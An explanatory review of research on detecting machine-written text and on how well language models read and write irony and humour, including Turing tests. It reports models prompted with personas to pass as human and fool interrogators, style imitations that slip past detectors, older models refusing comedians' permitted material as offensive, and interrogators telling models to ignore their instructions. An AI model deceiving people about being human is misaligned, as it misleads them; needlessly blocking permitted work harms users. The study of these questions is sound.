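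Ten annotators also chose the texts they liked best from six datasets. They preferred the human text only about half the time. They usually preferred it when they could easily tell who had written it, as with Chinese student essays. They were often wrong about the author of Russian and Arabic summaries and Arabic tweets, and for these they chose a machine-written version at least two-thirds of the time.

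The researchers suggest that people favour human writing once they recognise it. The Chinese essays may also have been easy to recognise because the machine-written ones were worse. Annotators described these as wordy and shallow, with abrupt transitions, which are good reasons to dislike any essay. But for emotional questions about subjects such as divorce and depression, three of four annotators preferred the machine's answers, partly because some of the human replies online were unkind.

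### Learning from mistakes

Editors who use language models at work have had a lot of practice at recognising machine-written text, but normally nobody tells them whether their guesses are right. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, tested whether readers improve when they get this feedback. They had GPT-4o continue the openings of many kinds of Czech text, including fiction and blogs. Then they paired about 100 words of each continuation with a similar extract from what the original author had written next.

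The 254 participants, mostly university students and graduates, each compared 17 pairs of texts and said which text in each pair a human had written. One randomly assigned group saw the correct answer after every pair, and the other saw only a total score at the end.

Participants who got immediate feedback were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who didn't. Their odds of a correct answer also rose by about 5% with each pair, while the group without feedback didn't improve. A few people without feedback were wrong most of the time, probably because they had noticed a real difference between human and machine text but mixed up which was which. Nobody in the feedback group made this mistake, since they could see that their rule was failing.

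Feedback made people's confidence a much better guide to whether they were right. People who got feedback were usually right when they felt very sure, while those who didn't were wrong most often when they felt surest, and were right less than half the time at the highest confidence level. Average confidence was about the same in both groups, at 4.2 with feedback and 4.3 without on a scale from 1 to 7.

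Part of the explanation is that participants tended to assume the more readable text was human, although they found the machine-written text easier to read in about 70% of pairs. Feedback weakened this assumption but did not remove it. Participants also expected machine-written text to be stiff and formal, like an official document, which misled them when a person had written formally or the model had written a lively story.

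The experiment doesn't show whether the skill lasts or works on text from other models, because participants took no later test and all the machine-written texts came from GPT-4o. Feedback made no difference in the profile experiments by Jakesch and colleagues, perhaps because their models imitated real profiles so closely that there was little to learn. Practice can also become tiring. On the JudgeGPT website, Loth and colleagues found that accuracy rose over the first 15 to 20 judgements but fell after about 30, when participants increasingly answered "fake".

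### Why the results differ

The percentages in these studies aren't directly comparable, because it is easier to choose between two texts than to judge one. A reader with a pair has twice as much text to go on and knows that exactly one of the two is machine-written. In signal detection theory, a reader with a sensitivity (d′) of 1 and no preference for either answer will be right about 69% of single texts and 76% of pairs. The table uses d′ to put the main results on one scale:

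| Study | Readers | Texts | Shown | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues, GPT-3 | Paid online participants | Stories, news and recipes, at least 100 words | Singly | 50% | 0.0 |
| Kalashnikova and colleagues | 214 people | Ten genres | Singly | 59% | 0.5 |
| Joos and colleagues | 214 LinkedIn users | Posts that a model had rewritten | Singly | 49% | 0.6 |
| Milička and colleagues, no feedback | Mostly students and graduates | Czech extracts, about 100 words | In pairs | 55% | 0.2 |
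| Milička and colleagues, feedback | Mostly students and graduates | Czech extracts, about 100 words | In pairs | 65% | 0.5 |
| Russell and colleagues, less experienced | 4 people | News and magazine articles, about 700 words | Singly | 52% | 0.1 |
| Russell and colleagues, experts | 5 selected editors and writers | News and magazine articles, about 700 words | Singly | 91% | 2.7 |
| *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, all texts | 19 specialists | 16 datasets | Mostly in pairs | 88% | 1.6 |
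| *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, Arabic tweets | 1 specialist | Tweets | Singly | 50% | 0.2 |

The d′ values are approximate because most come from published averages. The LinkedIn accuracy is low partly because "don't know" answers count as wrong.

On this scale, the Czech readers with feedback did about as well as the untrained LinkedIn readers. If they had judged texts one at a time, those Czech readers would probably have scored about 61% rather than 65%, and the specialists about 79% rather than 88%. Presentation therefore explains some of the gap between studies, but its effect is much smaller than the gap between the experts and the beginners in Russell and colleagues' study, who read the same 60 articles in the same way.

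People who often use language models are better at recognising machine-written text. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* describes a 2023 experiment by Biyang Guo and colleagues in which frequent users identified ChatGPT's answers with more than 90% accuracy. People who had rarely or never used a language model scored 48% in English and 54% in Chinese.

Yet Milička and colleagues found that people who often used AI did no better than others. They asked only how often participants used it, and someone may use a chatbot every day for recipes or spreadsheets without looking closely at its prose. One of the four poor performers in Russell and colleagues' first group used language models daily, but worked in finance and operations. Editors have to read machine-written sentences carefully enough to correct them, which is probably better practice.

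Knowing a subject isn't enough to recognise machine-written text about it, because a model can produce what an expert expects to see, such as a good training plan. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* describes experiments in which experienced running coaches often couldn't recognise machine-written training plans, and eight surgeons who reviewed research papers had trouble recognising machine-written abstracts. These samples are very small, but the results agree with those for lecturers in the previous section.

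Even the right kind of experience isn't always enough, since six of the ten writers and editors whom Russell and colleagues recruited failed to qualify as experts. Their study shows that some frequent users are extremely good at detecting machine-written text, but not that a typical one is. The entry test was deliberately hard, so some of the six may still have been much better than ordinary readers. General ability may matter as well as experience. In a 2024 experiment by Jason Chein and colleagues, people who were better at solving unfamiliar problems were better at detecting machine-written text, while those who spent more time on social media were not.

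The experts did even better by majority vote. Each made between 12 and 64 mistakes in 300 articles, but the majority made only one, because the experts relied on different clues and so made different mistakes. If their mistakes were completely unrelated, their individual scores would imply one or two wrong majority verdicts. Voting helps beginners much less. Five people as weak as the less experienced annotators, voting independently, would catch about 62% of machine-written articles and wrongly flag 53% of human ones. Real beginners would probably do worse, because many of them share the same false beliefs.

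Longer texts gave the experts more evidence, but length doesn't fully explain their success, because the beginners read the same long articles and failed. Genre can matter more than length. Chein and colleagues' participants correctly identified the source of 57% of news articles and 78% of social media comments, all written by either humans or GPT-3.5. An ordinary chatbot writes convincing news articles, but its social media comments often sound too tidy.

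Readers also have to keep up with how new models write. The experts had learned from models available by 2024. They were less confident about o1-pro's articles than about GPT-4o's, and for the o1-pro articles meant to sound human, they gave 15% of their judgements the lowest possible confidence rating. Their majority vote was still right about every article in that set. Russell and colleagues make no claim about social media posts, which are shorter and which people usually judge alone, in a few seconds.

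### How software compares

The best detection programs match the best people. On Russell and colleagues' 300 articles, a version of the commercial detector Pangram caught as many machine-written articles as the experts' majority vote, though it wrongly flagged 2.7% of the human ones. Another commercial program, GPTZero, caught 85%. The free programs caught between 15% and 80%, and did worst on o1-pro articles written to sound human.

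In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested three commercial detectors on text from newer models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). Pangram and Originality.ai are classifiers, programs trained on many examples of human and machine-written text to tell the two apart. GPTZero measures how predictable each word is and how much that predictability varies through the text.

The researchers used 495 human-written passages of about 500 words each, all from before 2022, by 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. They then had the models write passages, some from a short plain request and others in the style of a particular author whose work the models had been shown.

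| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages wrongly flagged | 0 of 495 | 0 of 495 | 19 of 495 (4%) |
| Plain machine-written passages missed | 0 of 297 | 2 of 297 (1%) | 1 of 297 (0.3%) |
| Style imitations missed | 30 of 297 (10%) | 32 of 297 (11%) | 53 of 297 (18%) |

The detectors caught almost every plain passage but missed between a tenth and nearly a fifth of the imitations. They did worst on scientific writing, where each missed about a quarter or more. For blog posts, the genre closest to social media, they missed 4%, 6% and 19%. Some of the misses were "mixed" verdicts, which classified a passage as partly machine-written. Counting these as correct would lower Pangram's share of missed imitations to 6% and GPTZero's to 9%.

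A detector that raises no false alarms in 495 passages could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as about 0.6%. At that rate, if only one post in a hundred were machine-written, more than a third of the posts it flagged would be human-written, even if it caught every machine-written post.

Epoch AI's passages were much longer than most posts. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, a working paper by Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas, includes passages of 50 words or fewer. According to a summary by Chicago Booth, where both work, they collected about 2,000 human passages from sources such as blogs, novels and restaurant reviews, and had four models write similar ones. Pangram almost never misclassified human or machine text, even in the shortest passages. So a short text can contain enough evidence to show that a machine wrote it, even if people can't use that evidence. This may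 not be true of a post whose author asked a model to imitate a particular person's style.

Among the general-purpose models tested in *Frontier models need only one text*, Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully machine-written texts, the same share as the detector Pangram, and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts in English. One of the paper's authors works at Pangram Labs, which makes Pangram. Unlike most detectors, these models can give reasons for their verdicts, and some of their reasons resemble the human annotators'. For example, they took precise factual detail as a sign that a person had supplied the ideas, and an explicit moral as a sign that a model had.

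They are also far cheaper than people. Russell and colleagues paid about $2.82 for each judgement, so five opinions on one article cost around $14. Checking a thousand documents with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol costs $27.

AI-altered text is harder for these models to recognise. When a person had supplied the ideas and AI had written or edited the wording, the best model, Claude Fable 5.2, detected the AI's involvement in 81% of cases. Some of the misses are hardly mistakes, because the researchers counted any human text that had passed through an AI model as AI-altered, and in one collection the lightest edits typically changed only 2% of the words.

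## Can language models understand and write irony?

If language models handled irony much worse than people do, an ironic post would be some evidence that a person wrote it. Reading and writing irony need separate tests. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards High-Level Semantic Intelligence* that a writer has to invent something as well as reason about meaning. A model might therefore recognise sarcasm reliably and still write feeble jokes.

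### What a sarcasm score measures

Researchers usually test a model's reading with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with agreed answers. For sarcasm, the model normally has to give a text one of two labels. *Small Wins Big* (2026) gave models one sentence at a time, each mixing Hindi and English, and told them to answer only "Sarcastic" or "Non-Sarcastic". The models couldn't see the surrounding conversation or answer that a sentence could be either.

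The score also depends on who labelled the posts. *Irony Detection, Reasoning and Understanding in Zero-shot Learning* (Yi, Xia and Long, 2025) describes six widely used collections. In one, *iSarcasm*, people labelled their own tweets. For another, researchers gathered tweets with irony hashtags and had linguistics students check them. Paid online workers labelled three collections of debate posts, and three undergraduates labelled comments from Reddit.

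If writers label their own posts, some sarcastic posts will contain no clue that a stranger could find, so even an ideal reader can't score 100%. If outside readers label the posts, their mistakes count as correct answers, and a model loses marks for recognising a sincere post that they took for sarcasm. Labels taken from hashtags cover only the sarcasm that people choose to tag.

Yi and colleagues trained older language programs on one collection and tested them on another. A program called RoBERTa scored 0.78 out of 1 when trained and tested on *iSarcasm*, and 0.70 when trained and tested on the hashtag collection. When trained on one and tested on the other, it scored only 0.43 and 0.55. It did much better across the three debate collections (0.70 to 0.79), which came from the same source and the same group of labellers. A program may therefore score well because it has learned the habits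 of one website or one group of labellers.

Low scores are also hard to interpret because people disagree with each other. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which GPT-4 judged sentiment and political stance about as well as people but struggled with sarcasm. However, the human judges may not have been a reliable standard. Bojić and colleagues (2025) compared people and models on the same kinds of judgement and found low reliability for sarcasm in both.

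### How well models read sarcasm

Toronto Metropolitan University's *Don't you get it?!* (2026) describes a study led by the computer scientist Andriy Miranskyy, which used 1.3 million Reddit comments to examine how well language models detect sarcasm. Commenters had marked their own sarcasm with "/s", and the study used these labels as the correct answers. In earlier work on the same comments, a panel of five people averaged 83% accuracy. An untuned version of the model behind ChatGPT identified about 70% of the sarcastic comments, and the team's fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama identified 83%.

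The fine-tuned model may not have read sarcasm as well as the panel. The panel's figure measures accuracy, while the university describes the models' figures as the share of sarcastic comments they caught, which leaves out false alarms. The fine-tuned model had also been trained on labelled examples. Fine-tuning made the models worse at other requests, so Miranskyy suggests running a sarcasm detector alongside a customer service chatbot to alert it when a user is sarcastic.

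Some general-purpose models now do very well without special training, at least when the post contains the clue. Haman (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, tested 59 inexpensive models on 1,000 short posts about academic research. The sarcastic posts praise a study lavishly while mentioning a fatal weakness. One describes being "genuinely thrilled" by a finding that holds up in every analysis, provided that participant 12 stays in the sample. Recognizing the sarcasm requires knowing that a sound result shouldn't depend on one person. Only 12 of the 59 models classified this post as sarcastic, and the rest classified it as sincere praise.

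Half of the posts were sarcastic ones that an old model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had misread. Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised all 500 of these as sarcastic, GPT-5 Mini recognised 99%, and Llama 3.2 3B, which is small enough to run on a home computer, recognised 4%. A model could score 100% on this half by calling every post sarcastic. The other 500 posts were evenly divided among sarcasm, sincere praise, sincere criticism, questions and remarks about procedure, and Gemini 2.5 Flash made almost no mistakes on them either. In this second half, the 59 models recognised an average of 52% of the sarcastic posts but at least 93% of the posts in every other category.

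GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote all the posts in Haman's test. He kept a post only if these two models and Claude Opus 4.1 gave it the same label, and then checked the labels himself. The test therefore left out any sarcasm that one of the three leading models had missed. It shows that some cheap models agree with expensive ones about clear cases, but not that they understand whatever people post.

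*Sarc7* (Gao, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) set five models a harder task, using 690 lines of dialogue from television shows, about half of them sarcastic. Four annotators sorted the sarcastic lines into seven types: self-deprecating, brooding, deadpan, polite, obnoxious, raging and manic. "Nice driving! Did you get your license in a cereal box?" is classed as obnoxious, for example. The models had to name the type or answer that a line wasn't sarcastic.

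The models' accuracy ranged from 34% to 57%, depending on the model and the instructions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest when told to reason step by step, but answering "not sarcastic" every time would have scored about 51%. Another set of instructions told the models to name the emotion of the situation and of the remark, then look for a mismatch. Here is how Claude did with each, next to a fifth trained annotator:

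| | Sarcastic lines given the right type | Non-sarcastic lines recognised | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, step by step | 22% | 91% | 57% |
| Claude, comparing emotions | 38% | 66% | 52% |
| Fifth annotator | about 60% | 95% | about 78% |

The first column and the annotator's overall accuracy combine the published rates for each type. Comparing emotions helped Claude identify more types correctly, but it also led Claude to label a third of the non-sarcastic lines as sarcastic. All five models misclassified friendly teasing about "Liars' Lane" as obnoxious sarcasm.

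These scores understate how often the models detected sarcasm, because a model that labelled polite sarcasm as deadpan got no credit. People also find the types hard to tell apart, and the fifth annotator correctly labelled only 39% of the brooding lines. Still, the annotator did far better than any of the models. Newer models have since replaced all of those tested.

In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026) compared models with 211 students. The students and models answered 40 questions about 240 sentences, including sarcastic ones such as "I love your shirt, for now". They rated each sentence from 1 to 10 on qualities such as how sarcastic or concerning it was.

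GPT-4's average answers for each kind of sentence were closest to the students', with correlations of roughly 0.60 to 0.90. Llama 3.2 3B's correlations often fell below 0.40 for sarcasm, jokes and slang. The researchers also compared which sentences the students and the models treated as similar. For sarcastic sentences, Llama's pattern was almost unrelated to the students' in the first round (a correlation of 0.007). GPT-4 again came closest, but two groups of students generally resembled each other more than any model resembled them.

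Google's Gemma 4 31B, released in 2026, did not show a clearly more human pattern of answers than two older, smaller Gemma models. But the study measured how closely the models' answers matched students' opinions about isolated sentences. Nobody had written those sentences to a particular reader on a particular occasion, so there was no author's intention for a model to get right or wrong.

Real remarks are made in a particular situation, and a model can miss that situation even when the transcript describes it. For *Introducing sAIrcasm*, Battista (2025) built a version of ChatGPT to find sarcasm and gave it examples from restaurant reviews, tweets and Mark Twain's stories. She then had it annotate the transcript of a 16-minute video in which cooks recreate a pizza-making video game. It marked 42 remarks as sarcastic, and Battista judged 39 of those labels correct. The free version of ChatGPT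 marked only seven, and she found six of those questionable.

Battista reports 93% accuracy, but this is the share of the tool's sarcasm flags that were correct, and it doesn't count the sarcasm the tool missed. She also built the tool and was the only person who judged its answers. One of its three errors was flagging "Nailed it", which people often say after failing. Its explanation was that the comment followed a chaotic attempt, but the speaker had just won the game. The tool dropped all three incorrect flags when Battista told it to reread the context, but her request was a strong hint that its answers were wrong.

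### Jokes, headlines and insults in blind tests

The best-known blind comparison of model and human humour is by Gorenz and Schwarz (2024), who used the now very old ChatGPT 3.5. According to PsyPost's *AI outshines humans in humor*, 105 online workers and the model did the same three writing tasks, and 200 other people rated the results. In one task, they had to complete an insult such as "Listening to that was like…". Chortle's *ChatGPT writes funnier jokes than humans* (2024) gives the average ratings:

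| Task | ChatGPT | People | Human writers whom ChatGPT beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funny meanings for acronyms | 2.45 | 2.11 | 73% |
| Filling in a blank | 2.44 | 2.29 | 63% |
| Insults | 3.01 | 2.20 | 87% |

The model did best at the task most like writing a sarcastic reply. However, it was compared with people who weren't comedians, and Literary Hub's *A USC study finds that some people think AI is as funny* objects that most people can't write comedy well or consistently.

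In a second experiment, Gorenz and Schwarz compared the model with professional writers. They gave ChatGPT 50 headlines from *The Onion* and had it write 20 more. Another 200 people rated the headlines without knowing who had written them, according to the University of Southern California. *The Onion*'s headlines were rated higher on average by 48.8% of them and ChatGPT's by 36.9%, while the rest had no preference.

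Later comparisons have mostly found that people rate jokes by models and humans about equally. Joshi (2025), in *Evaluating Human Perception and Bias in AI-Generated Humor*, collected ratings from 174 people. Jokes by Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 2.97 on a five-point scale, and human jokes from an existing collection averaged 2.95. Three raters had first screened the human jokes for quality, and the model's jokes went through the same screening, so the experiment compared selected jokes rather than typical ones.

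In *The Roast of GPT4o* (2nd Workshop on Computational Humor, 2026), Jens Lemmens and colleagues asked people to rate snippets from Comedy Central celebrity roasts and from roasts written by GPT-4o, without telling them which were which. The ratings didn't differ significantly, although GPT-4o reused certain phrases to sound like a comedian. The researchers call the experiment exploratory, and the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the roasts were equally funny.

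In another test, the audience didn't know they were taking part in a comparison. Cracked's *Study: A.I. Just As Funny As Human Late-Night Comedy Writers* describes how a joke-writing program and a human comedy writer each had three days to write punchlines on the same news topics. Comedians performed the jokes at a club in North Hollywood without knowing which were whose, and the researchers measured the laughter. The program did about as well as the writer. However, a comedian can improve a joke through voice and timing, which a written post lacks.

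Two groups of posts can also have equal average ratings even when the best posts in one group are better. Live Science's *AI creates better and funnier memes than people, study shows* reports that participants in a 2025 study often rated AI-made memes more favourably. But people had helped to make many of the top-rated memes, according to Neuroscience News' *Can AI Be Funny?* Zhikun Wu, one of the researchers, said the best results came when people selected and refined what the AI produced. Someone who wants a funny post can similarly ask an AI for twenty jokes and publish the best one.

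Blind human ratings of the newest models are harder to find, partly because many researchers use models as judges. In *HumorGen* (2026), which included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two models judged 42,000 pairs of jokes on one benchmark, while people judged 60 pairs. *HumorRank* (2026) offers some support for this method. When both jokes in a pair were funny, models agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other.

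Other results are less reassuring. In a paper in Miller and colleagues' volume, Agrawal and Mamidi had five Qwen3 models write jokes on 50 themes. An automated judge ranked the models in exact order of size, but human readers found no significant overall difference. They preferred the largest model only on themes where readers agreed with each other. In another paper in the volume, Fettach and colleagues had five leading models play 9,894 rounds of the party game Cards Against Humanity, picking the funniest of ten cards. The models matched people's choices more often than chance, but they agreed with each other much more than with people, partly because a card's position affected the models' choices.

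SemEval, a series of competitions for language software, had human annotators choose the funnier of two texts in its 2026 humour task. Three professional comedians rated 200 jokes by GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, for another paper in the workshop volume. That paper tested whether software can measure originality, so it doesn't show how GPT-5.4 compares with human writers.

### Irony by default and on request

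Nearly all of these experiments asked a model to be funny. Unless asked, chatbots tend to write in a neutral or cheerful tone, and the editors who were so good at recognising machine-written articles took the lack of jokes as a clue. But a model that doesn't joke in a news article may still be able to joke if asked. In Haman's benchmark, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote both the sarcastic and the sincere posts, depending on his instructions.

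More detailed instructions can help models write sarcasm. Gao and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100 sarcastic remarks from a plain request, then another 100 from a request that specified the emotion, the shock value, the degree of mismatch and how much the remark should depend on the conversation. Human evaluators preferred the second kind 38% more often, but they were judging whether the remarks fitted the requested type, not how funny they were. In one example, somebody suggests packing for Mars, and the model replies that a barren rock with no oxygen sounds "like a total dream come true". The sarcasm is obvious, but the joke isn't very original.

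Professional comedians in 2023 workshops described the material language models wrote for them as boring and full of stereotypes, according to The Decoder's *AI walks into comedy club and promptly gets booed off stage*. One compared it to "cruise ship comedy material from the 1950s, but a bit less racist". The models also blocked some of the comedians' attempts to write from their own cultural perspective as potentially offensive. Such filters could especially hinder sarcasm, which needs a target, but those models are now several generations old.

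A better test of default behaviour would ask a model for two posts about the same events, one with a plain request and one with a request for sarcasm, and have readers rate how sarcastic each post seems. Even the plain request might produce a post that seems sarcastic, if its inspiring lines are trite enough for a weary reader to take them for parody.

### Does irony need an intention?

Some people would say a model can't be ironic, however good its jokes are. In *Irony Machines*, an essay in *Australian Literary Studies*, Barbour (2025) observes that models learn from an enormous number of explicit statements, while an ironist means something she doesn't state. He asks how any calculation could "conjure the unsaid up from the said". In his view, computer scientists have avoided the problem by collecting posts marked "#sarcasm" or "/s" and looking for outward signs of irony. He accepts that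 this works well for detecting sarcasm, which he calls the crudest form of irony, but doubts it can recover what the writer meant.

Barbour then compares two views of irony. The literary critic Paul de Man thought that nobody can be certain they have understood it, because any evidence that a writer is joking might be part of another joke, and so might any further evidence. The philosopher John Searle distinguished what a sentence means from what a speaker means by it. "The window is open" can be a request to close the window or, at a diplomatic meeting, a hint that negotiation is possible. Searle thought that shared principles connect the two meanings, and Barbour concedes that a model could learn to recognise irony if irony depended only on public rules.

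Barbour thinks irony also requires an inner life that the speaker can keep private. An ironist needs one audience that understands and another, perhaps imaginary, that takes the words literally. The first audience has to recognise that the speaker has thoughts she can keep to herself. Barbour draws on the sociologist Georg Simmel, who argued that people, unlike other objects, can deliberately reveal or hide what is inside them. Barbour concludes that anyone who wants to build an ironic machine will need a better account of how people live with language and with each other, but he doesn't claim that irony is uniquely human or that machines will never manage it.

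His opening puzzle is less serious than it looks, because the text that models learn from includes ironic remarks together with replies from people who got the joke, explained it or missed it. These replies often state what the ironic writer left unsaid. Yi and colleagues tested GPT's ability to restate ironic posts in plain words and found the results promising. De Man's regress is not a special problem for machines either, since it applies equally to human readers.

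The argument from intention is stronger. If a model doesn't intend readers to recognize that its words aren't sincere, it can produce ironic-looking sentences but can't be ironic itself. Planning ahead, as when a model chooses a rhyme before writing the line, isn't the same as having that intention. The argument still allows for irony in machine-written posts, since a comedian who publishes a chatbot's parody has the necessary intention. The intention is missing only when no person is responsible for the joke, as with an automated account that publishes text no person has read.

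A joke may not need feeling behind it to be funny. Veale (2026), in *Side-Splitter*, notes that an automated joke generator has no group to defend and no opponents to resent, but adds that a neutral comic can still be funny by being equally cutting to everybody. GPT-4o presumably felt no contempt for the celebrities it roasted, but readers rated its insults about as highly as the human ones.

Readers' opinion of a text changes when they know its source. The usual reply to the argument from intention, that readers judge the text and have no access to the mind behind it, is therefore true only of readers who don't know the source. In Joshi's experiment, people who didn't know that a model had written the jokes rated them 3.34 out of 5 on average, while those who knew rated them 2.93. Princeton Center for Digital Humanities' *Everyone prefers human writers even AI* (2025) reports a similar result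 from 556 people who compared texts rewritten in various styles. They rated the same text differently depending on whether it was labelled as human or AI writing.

So readers care who is joking, and they may be right to, since laughing at a friend's joke is partly a response to the friend. But in both experiments they had to be told who the author was. If they read a model's joke without being told, the model's lack of intention doesn't change the words they see.

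## Does irony or humour show that a person wrote the text?

Models can write passable jokes on request, so irony doesn't prove that a person wrote a post. It is still evidence of a person if it is more common in human posts than in machine-written ones, and there are good reasons to expect that it is.

### The case for irony

Irony relies on knowledge that writer and reader share. Suppose the members of a forum have complained all week about a moderator who deletes harmless posts. When he deletes another, somebody writes, "Finally, I feel safe," and the regulars understand at once. A model asked to comment on the deletion would have no information about that week unless the user described it, so it would probably write something more general.

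Sarcasm can also cause offence, since it usually has a target, and companies that sell chatbots train them to be polite. The third reason is that chatbots use a helpful, neutral or cheerful tone by default. Someone who asks for a post about a cancelled flight and publishes the first answer will usually publish something earnest.

The strongest argument that irony points to a human writer is based on what people ask chatbots for. Most people who use a chatbot to write a post make a plain request, and plain requests rarely produce irony, so an ironic post probably came from a person. This argument can hold even if models write good jokes. It fails if many people ask models for irony, or if readers often see irony where there isn't any.

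Two of the reasons also have limits. A user can give the model the shared context by pasting a week of forum posts into the prompt. And whoever publishes a sarcastic post faces the consequences if it offends people. Someone posting under her own name may lose friends, but the owner of a hundred fake accounts can abandon any of them, and can choose a model with few restrictions.

### Turing tests from 2023 and 2024

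No study has directly tested whether irony or humour in a post shows that a person wrote it. The closest evidence comes from Turing tests, in which an interrogator questions a "witness" that may be a person or a machine. Interrogators can ask for a joke or insult the witness to see how it reacts, so these tests show how people interpret humour and rudeness when deciding whether the witness is human.

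The largest test was an online game called "Human or Not?". According to *Who are you?* (2026), more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with a person or a model, and 68% of their guesses were right. They correctly identified 73% of human partners and 60% of bots, so they were about 1.8 times as likely to call a person human as to call a bot human. When two people were paired, each was trying to work out whether the other was human, so they spent some of their two minutes proving that they were human.

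In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) analysed 4,730 games played on a public website. In each game, which lasted up to five minutes, one player asked the questions and the other only had to seem human. Questioners judged human players to be human in 66% of games, and GPT-4 to be human in 6% to 49.7%, depending on the prompt. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules to turn what people type into replies, passed as human in 22% of games.

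In a more controlled experiment, Jones and Bergen randomly assigned each of 402 interrogators one witness to question (*People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, 2024). The interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human in 54% of games, GPT-3.5 in 50%, ELIZA in 22% and real people in 67%. Jones and Bergen count GPT-4's result as a pass because it wasn't significantly different from 50%. But the interrogators could tell the difference to some extent, since they judged real people to be human significantly more often than they did GPT-4. The gap corresponds to a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.3, lower than the LinkedIn readers' 0.6.

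The instructions that made GPT-4 convincing as a human called for humour. The most successful prompt of 2023, which Jones and Bergen reused with small changes in 2024, told the model that it was "young and kind of sassy" and might make fun of the interrogator. It also told the model to have an unusual sense of humour, type in lower case, swear occasionally and find it funny that it had to defend being human. A single paragraph of instructions was enough to produce this tone, which is unlike a chatbot's usual one.

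However, too much attitude could make a model seem less human. The best prompt was a lightly edited version of an earlier one that had succeeded in 39% of games, and the edits told the model to be less informal. Several other prompts in the 2023 study, labelled "sardonic", succeeded in only 20% to 35% of games, although they also differed from the best one in other ways. When interrogators in 2024 judged a witness to be a machine, whether it was actually a person, GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, their most common reasons were that the witness seemed to be forcing a persona, was too informal or lacked personality. One of Jones and Bergen's examples of a tone that sounded like ChatGPT is the mildly wry "Ah, the endless grind". A joke can therefore make a text seem more machine-like if it sounds like one a chatbot would make.

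### The three-party test

In Turing's original game, the interrogator questions a person and a machine at the same time and has to say which is which. This is harder for the machine, because the interrogator can compare it directly with a real person. The result is also clearer because exactly one of the two witnesses is human, so interrogators can't do badly just because they are generally too suspicious or too trusting.

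Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, recruited 126 psychology students at their university and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays research participants. Interrogators held two chats side by side for five minutes. Everyone played four rounds as interrogator and four as a human witness, for 1,023 games in total. Some models received only a basic prompt, with instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human and background facts such as recent news. Others also received instructions to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang.

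In a third study, 205 people from Prolific played games that lasted a full 15 minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so GPT-5 took its place. The table shows how often interrogators chose the machine as the human:

| Machine | Students, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
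| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 with the persona over the real person in 73% of its games, compared with the 50% expected if they couldn't tell the difference. They could reliably identify ELIZA, so they weren't answering at random. When they had three times as long, they exchanged nearly three times as many messages but still didn't beat chance against the persona models.

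When GPT-4.5 had only the basic prompt, interrogators chose it as the human in 36% of games and correctly identified the person in the other 64%. The basic prompt told the model to pass as human but didn't describe how. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggests that models are better at appearing human than at working out what would make them appear human.

This supports one part of the case for irony, because a model's default manner helps people recognise it. A text that departs from that manner is some evidence of a person, as long as nobody asked the model for the departure. But giving the model a short description of a character removed people's advantage in recognising it. Jones told the university that suitably prompted models can show "the same tone, directness, humor and fallibility as humans". The experiment can't show how much of this was due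 to humour, because the persona also changed the model's age, slang, interests and social manner.

The students questioned other students from the same campus and did better than the Prolific workers, perhaps because they could ask about shared context, such as the latest slang or where to have lunch. Even so, they picked the GPT-4.5 persona as the human over a fellow student in more than two-thirds of games. The researchers had told the models some of what the students would know, including the current psychology courses. An in-joke about a particular lecturer would probably have been harder to prepare for, but nobody measured how well such jokes worked.

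### How interrogators used humour and rudeness

Jones and Bergen sorted the interrogators' questions into categories. The broad group of social and emotional questions includes asking for a joke, asking about opinions, feelings and human experiences, insulting the witness, and asking it to say something offensive. Interrogators asked such questions in 25% of games in 2024 and 50% in 2026. In 2024, about 24% of the reasons for verdicts concerned social and emotional qualities such as personality and sense of humour, compared with 10% for knowledge and reasoning.

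In a 2023 study, interrogators judged whether a witness was a person or a machine, and testing the witness's humour was one of the strategies they used most often in games they judged correctly. This may not mean that humour is a good test, because the witness was a machine in 83% of the games, so an interrogator who always answered "machine" would have been right that often. Interrogators who asked for a joke may also have already suspected a machine and been readier to say so, which would have made them more accurate in this study even if the joke didn't help them decide.

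The 2024 figures have the same problem, because three-quarters of the witnesses were machines. Interrogators who asked about human experiences were right in 75% of games, and those who asked about logic or maths were right in 78%. In the 2026 study, where every game had one person and one machine, asking about human experiences was one of the least effective strategies. Jones and Bergen suggest that models imitate such answers easily because their training data contains so much text about topics like love and weather. The same may apply to humour, since the training data also includes many jokes.

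The most accurate verdicts in 2026 followed much odder questions. Some interrogators typed nonsense, and others told the model to ignore its instructions. Few people did either, and those who did may have been better interrogators anyway. A reader of a finished post can't try either approach unless the author answers comments.

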